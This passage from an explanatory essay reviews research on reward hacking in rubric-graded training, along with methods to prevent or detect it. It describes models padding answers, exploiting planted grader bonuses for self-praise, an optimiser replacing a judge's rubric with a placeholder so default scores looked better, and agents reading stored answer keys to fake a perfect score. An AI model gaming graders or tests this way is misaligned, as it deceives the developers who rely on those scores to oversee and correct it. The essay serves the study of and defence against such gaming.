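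The judges without rubrics still had written criteria, so the experiment compares a detailed rubric for each question with a general one that favours short, accurate answers. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table. The judges were to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that was fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a longer answer would score lower than a shorter one with the same proportion of false claims. Patients or doctors might have valued the extra coverage more than these judges did.

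But the judges' complaints are plausible, and using the strong grader didn't eliminate the problems they described. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, the strong grader cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss probably comes from the rubrics. The researchers did not test whether giving more weight to errors would prevent it.

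The original medical model also met about 75 per cent of the criteria, by weight, when shown the rubric. Training under the weak grader never raised that figure above 38 per cent for a model that couldn't see the rubric. So the model could already meet most of the criteria and mainly lacked information about what they were. A debater that could read the judge's rubric would have that information from the start.

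### Hiding some of the criteria

McHugh preferred not to show war gamers how the umpires evaluated their moves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with models. At each training step, they left a random selection of the criteria out of the score, so that meeting a particular criterion was never certain to earn a reward. They left out the same criteria for all the answers to a question at that step, which kept the scores comparable.

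They were mainly worried about generic criteria, such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics. A model that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion on every question, whatever the summary says. In their ordinary training run on science questions, the answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

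The training grader was again GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured progress on separate tests. For the largest model trained, hiding about half of the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Hiding 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave no gain.

The model still got worse after its peak, but more slowly. In science, its score fell by 16.4 points with half of the criteria hidden and by 21.5 points with none hidden. The peaks differed little, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from the method. The researchers ran each condition once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

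Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria both reward tidy organisation and each is independently hidden half the time, at least one still counts 75% of the time. When Yang and colleagues hid similar criteria together, the stronger judge's scores improved further.

Hiding criteria doesn't add any that the rubric lacks. Over many steps, the model is still scored against the same rubric on average. If no criterion penalises false statements, the model can make them freely at every step.

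### Attacking the rubric before training

To find missing criteria, someone has to look for bad answers that would score well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had language models do this before training began. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, a criterion about the meaning of convergence is worded so loosely that an answer with a wrong definition meets it.

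In each of up to seven rounds, one model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. If a grader gives it full marks and another model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The bad answer must score lower under the new rubric, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model had written in a single attempt identified the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for the revised rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, and some of the revisions seem to have penalised good answers.

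Prussian rulebooks often grew as officers tried to cover more cases, but these rubrics barely grew. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. Most of the improvement came from rewording criteria.

Yang and colleagues then trained three models on the revised rubrics and compared them with models trained on other rubrics. The revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. Padding is a common way to game a rubric, so this suggests that the models gamed the revised rubrics less, but the researchers call the evidence indirect. A direct test would count false credits throughout training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

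Seven rounds of attack are also far fewer than the attempts a model makes in training, and the attacker may miss weaknesses that the trained model will find. These rubrics stay fixed once training starts, whereas the naval college at Newport kept revising its rules as it used them. Developers could, however, repeat the attacks using answers from the model being trained.

### Noticing when the gaming starts

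A developer who can't prevent gaming might at least stop training when the gaming starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created test cases by planting biases in a grader, which gave a bonus to any answer that contained certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

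A small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded habit already went with good answers, which may also make the habit harder to recognise as a trick. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 per cent before training, 47.4 per cent after ordinary training and 36.1 per cent after training with the bonus for self-praise.

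The researchers then gave an AI agent the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but did not tell it about the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed and searched for when the change began. It found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six.

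A habit such as self-praise is fairly easy to spot once someone compares old and new answers, but real gaming may combine several subtler habits. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent only reports the problem, so someone still has to correct the grader or the rubric before training can continue safely.

Mahmoud and colleagues also have a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubrics reward. Under the weak grader, it stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But the measure's standard is answers written to the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. Under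 the strong grader, the likelihood kept rising until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Checks that outrank the judge

Some rules, such as the word limit on Kenton's critics, can be checked without a judge. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that these checks should be able to overrule a model judge.

Wahi's evidence comes from systems for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and software, in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Like training a model, this process searches for whatever raises the score. In one case, the rewriting model was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of software closer to those of human experts, but it replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the evaluation program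 entered 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. Because 3 was close to the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

Checking that the judge had returned a rating would have stopped this. In Wahi's revised system, a change must pass such mechanical checks, and then a model judge must approve it. The judge can't overrule a failed check. The system keeps the change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. It also includes test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In an earlier version, agents had found stored answer keys and scored 100 per cent when their true rate was 68 per cent. Running agents where they can't reach those files prevents this.

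The report is one engineer's account of particular systems, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how well the checks would work elsewhere. Wahi also acknowledges that the approving judge is still a language model with the usual weaknesses. When the judge rejects a change, the optimising model receives the judge's objections and can learn to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problem.

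A program could check quotations in a debate. A text search would have exposed the quotations that Kenton's critic invented, but the judge would still have had to decide whether a genuine quotation supported the critic's objection.
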